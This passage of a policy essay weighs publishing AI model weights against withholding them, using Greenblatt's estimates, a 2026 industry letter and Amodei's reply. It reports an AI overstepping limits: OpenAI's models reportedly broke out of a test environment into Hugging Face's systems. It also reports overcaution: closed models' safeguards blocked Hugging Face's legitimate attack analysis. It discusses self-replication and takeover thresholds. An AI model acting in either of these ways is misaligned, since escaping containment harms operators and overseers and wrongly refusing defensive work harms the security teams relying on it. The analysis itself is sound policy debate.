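The estimate's main weakness is that the same arithmetic applies if open release makes later AI more dangerous. Increasing that danger by one part in 3,200 would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably harmful on balance. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open release reduces the danger more than it increases it, and nobody has measured either effect.

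One commenter on the post thought Greenblatt overestimated the benefit to safety research. The commenter wrote that researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Others expected researchers to move to larger models as the tools improved, and noted that people already used a 70-billion-parameter model.

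If the commenter is right, a developer could publish a small model and host the large one. Researchers would keep most of the benefit, and the small model would become dangerous later than the large one. Filtering virology out of the small model's training data would also cost the developer less, because customers mostly want the large model.

Greenblatt acknowledges that the benefits would be much lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models, and that open release probably wouldn't be worth the deaths if he expected governments and companies to handle later dangers well.

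### What he declines to advocate, and when his view changes

Greenblatt does not campaign for publishing these models, because the benefit is uncertain and would come with "a large tax in blood." But he thinks people who are mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against publishing them either, because it probably helps them, and fighting the many people who like open models would lose them political support.

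He is also unconvinced that campaigners should oppose early releases to set a precedent for more dangerous ones, which was part of MIRI's reasoning in 2024. He does want people to press companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about how dangerous their models are. He would consider it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model that may be above this threshold, unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision.

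He expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks releasing them openly is probably bad too. He would also oppose a release that revealed important unpublished advances in how to build AI.

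He wrote this in June 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. That is reason enough to check current models against his thresholds before applying his conclusion to them, although breaking into other systems is not the same as models copying themselves and surviving.

Safeguards could reduce the deaths on the other side of his comparison. Greenblatt suggests that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that strict checks on synthetic DNA orders could remove most of it at this level of capability. If filtering cut 100,000 expected deaths to a third and the checks then prevented half of the rest, about 17,000 would remain. A developer that waited until governments required such checks would lose some research time, but far fewer people would die.

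### Defence and the July 2026 letter

Greenblatt thinks open weights help mainly against a future takeover. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the July letter from technology companies against broad restrictions, argues that they also help against current attacks.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights, but they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and fix them. The signatories add that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that a society that relies on a few of them has single points of failure.

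Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI agents is their best example. CBS News reports that the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models on its own machines instead. Without them, it would have lost time while investigating the break-in.

The example supports having some capable open-weight models, which already existed, more than it supports publishing a stronger one. Developers of hosted models could also approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, though that wouldn't help a small company that hadn't been approved before it was attacked.

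Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website within days. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely", especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting people from it would take years.

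If Amodei is right about biology, withholding weights also hurts defenders less there. Factories, trials and distribution take up most of those years, and getting a model a few months sooner can't shorten them by much. In software, a defender with a good model can find a flaw and patch it within days. The letter's argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for pathogens.

Amodei wants to settle such questions with the mandatory tests that Anthropic proposed. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* reports that Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which signed the letter, has also called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for open and closed models. But the US government is not gathering evidence from such tests for open-weight models. UDN's *開放權重AI模型 再成華府焦點*, citing Reuters, reports that the Trump administration told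 leading developers in the summer of 2026 that it would leave these models out of its voluntary safety tests.

Both sides have money at stake. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out, Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. OpenAI and Google signed the letter anyway, so business interests don't explain every position.

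### Power that nobody can take back

Some defenders of open release worry less about lost time than about who will control AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 that there is something "inherently problematic" in the idea that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander says open weights could decide whether people enter the future as free farmers or as serfs of the AI companies. He thinks there are other ways to stay free, but they are fewer and harder.

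A developer that can withdraw a model has power over everyone who depends on it. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, every customer lost access at once, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Nobody could have done this to people running an open-weight model on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, while users of an open-weight model can change its behaviour.

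Concentrated power is a permanent harm only if it lasts. A company may dominate a market for five years and then lose to a competitor or be broken up by a court. Its customers will have paid too much in the meantime, but that harm is mostly reparable. A government that used AI to detect and crush all opposition could stay in power for the rest of its subjects' lives. The harm to them would be permanent, and they would have lost the means to respond to it.

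Open weights seem to protect people better against dependence on a company than against domination by a state. Anyone can keep using a published model, but Alexander notes that they can't improve on it without enormous computing power, so the leading companies stay ahead. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority. He considers open weights irrelevant to this threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

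Efforts to control a dangerous open-weight model could also concentrate power. Mowshowitz expects these efforts to lead to mass surveillance if governments react too late. An open release could therefore cause the kind of permanent loss its defenders hope to prevent.

Withholding models also entrenches power more when more developers do it. One company keeping a model private changes little if others publish theirs, but a law against all capable open-weight models would change much more. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warn of rules that entrench the largest companies in the name of safety. The risk of entrenched power is therefore a stronger argument against a general ban than against a single developer's decision to wait.

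### When both choices risk a permanent loss

Both releasing a model openly and withholding it can lead to permanent loss, so permanence alone is not a reason to prefer either. The developer has to compare how likely each loss is, how large it is, and when it would happen. If only release could lead to permanent loss, the developer would have a reason to wait whenever it expected to learn more.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model whose weights are public has a 20% chance of causing a permanent harm of 1,000 units. Publishing the weights immediately then has an expected loss of 20. Suppose also that withholding them for five years has a 1.5% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,500 units, because research comes too late or power becomes entrenched. Withholding then has an expected loss of 22.5, so publishing is slightly better. If that chance were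 1%, the expected loss from withholding would be 15, so withholding would be better.

A developer can also withhold the weights for one year, find out whether the model is dangerous, and publish it if it is safe. If the loss from withholding builds up evenly over the five years, it reaches 4.5 after one year. The developer loses 4.5 if the model is safe and the full 22.5 if it is dangerous, for an expected loss of 6.3. But if the first year determines the whole loss, for example because one company gains a lead that nobody can overtake, withholding for one year loses as much as withholding for five.

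| Expected loss | Loss from withholding builds up over five years | All of it comes from the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 | 20 |
| Withhold for five years | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Withhold for one year, then publish if safe | 6.3 | 22.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who opposes a short delay has to argue that a permanent loss from withholding the model is likely in the next few months, not just possible, and large enough to outweigh the harm the delay might prevent.

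The developer can also reduce the loss from withholding by giving vetted researchers and defenders access to the model. If this halved the loss, the 22.5 would fall to 11.25, and waiting would be better than publishing at once even when everything depends on the first year.

Governments face a similar choice about whether to restrict open release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act later. This left the government able to restrict future models, but not models that developers published in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that in November 2026 a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support"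 for open-weight models.

How soon an equally capable open-weight model would appear affects both the danger added by releasing a model and the loss from withholding it. If another developer will publish an equal model in four months, publishing now adds only four months of danger, and withholding the weights delays researchers and defenders by only four months. An advocate of open release can't consistently claim both that a model adds little danger because others will soon match it and that withholding it would set back safety research by years.
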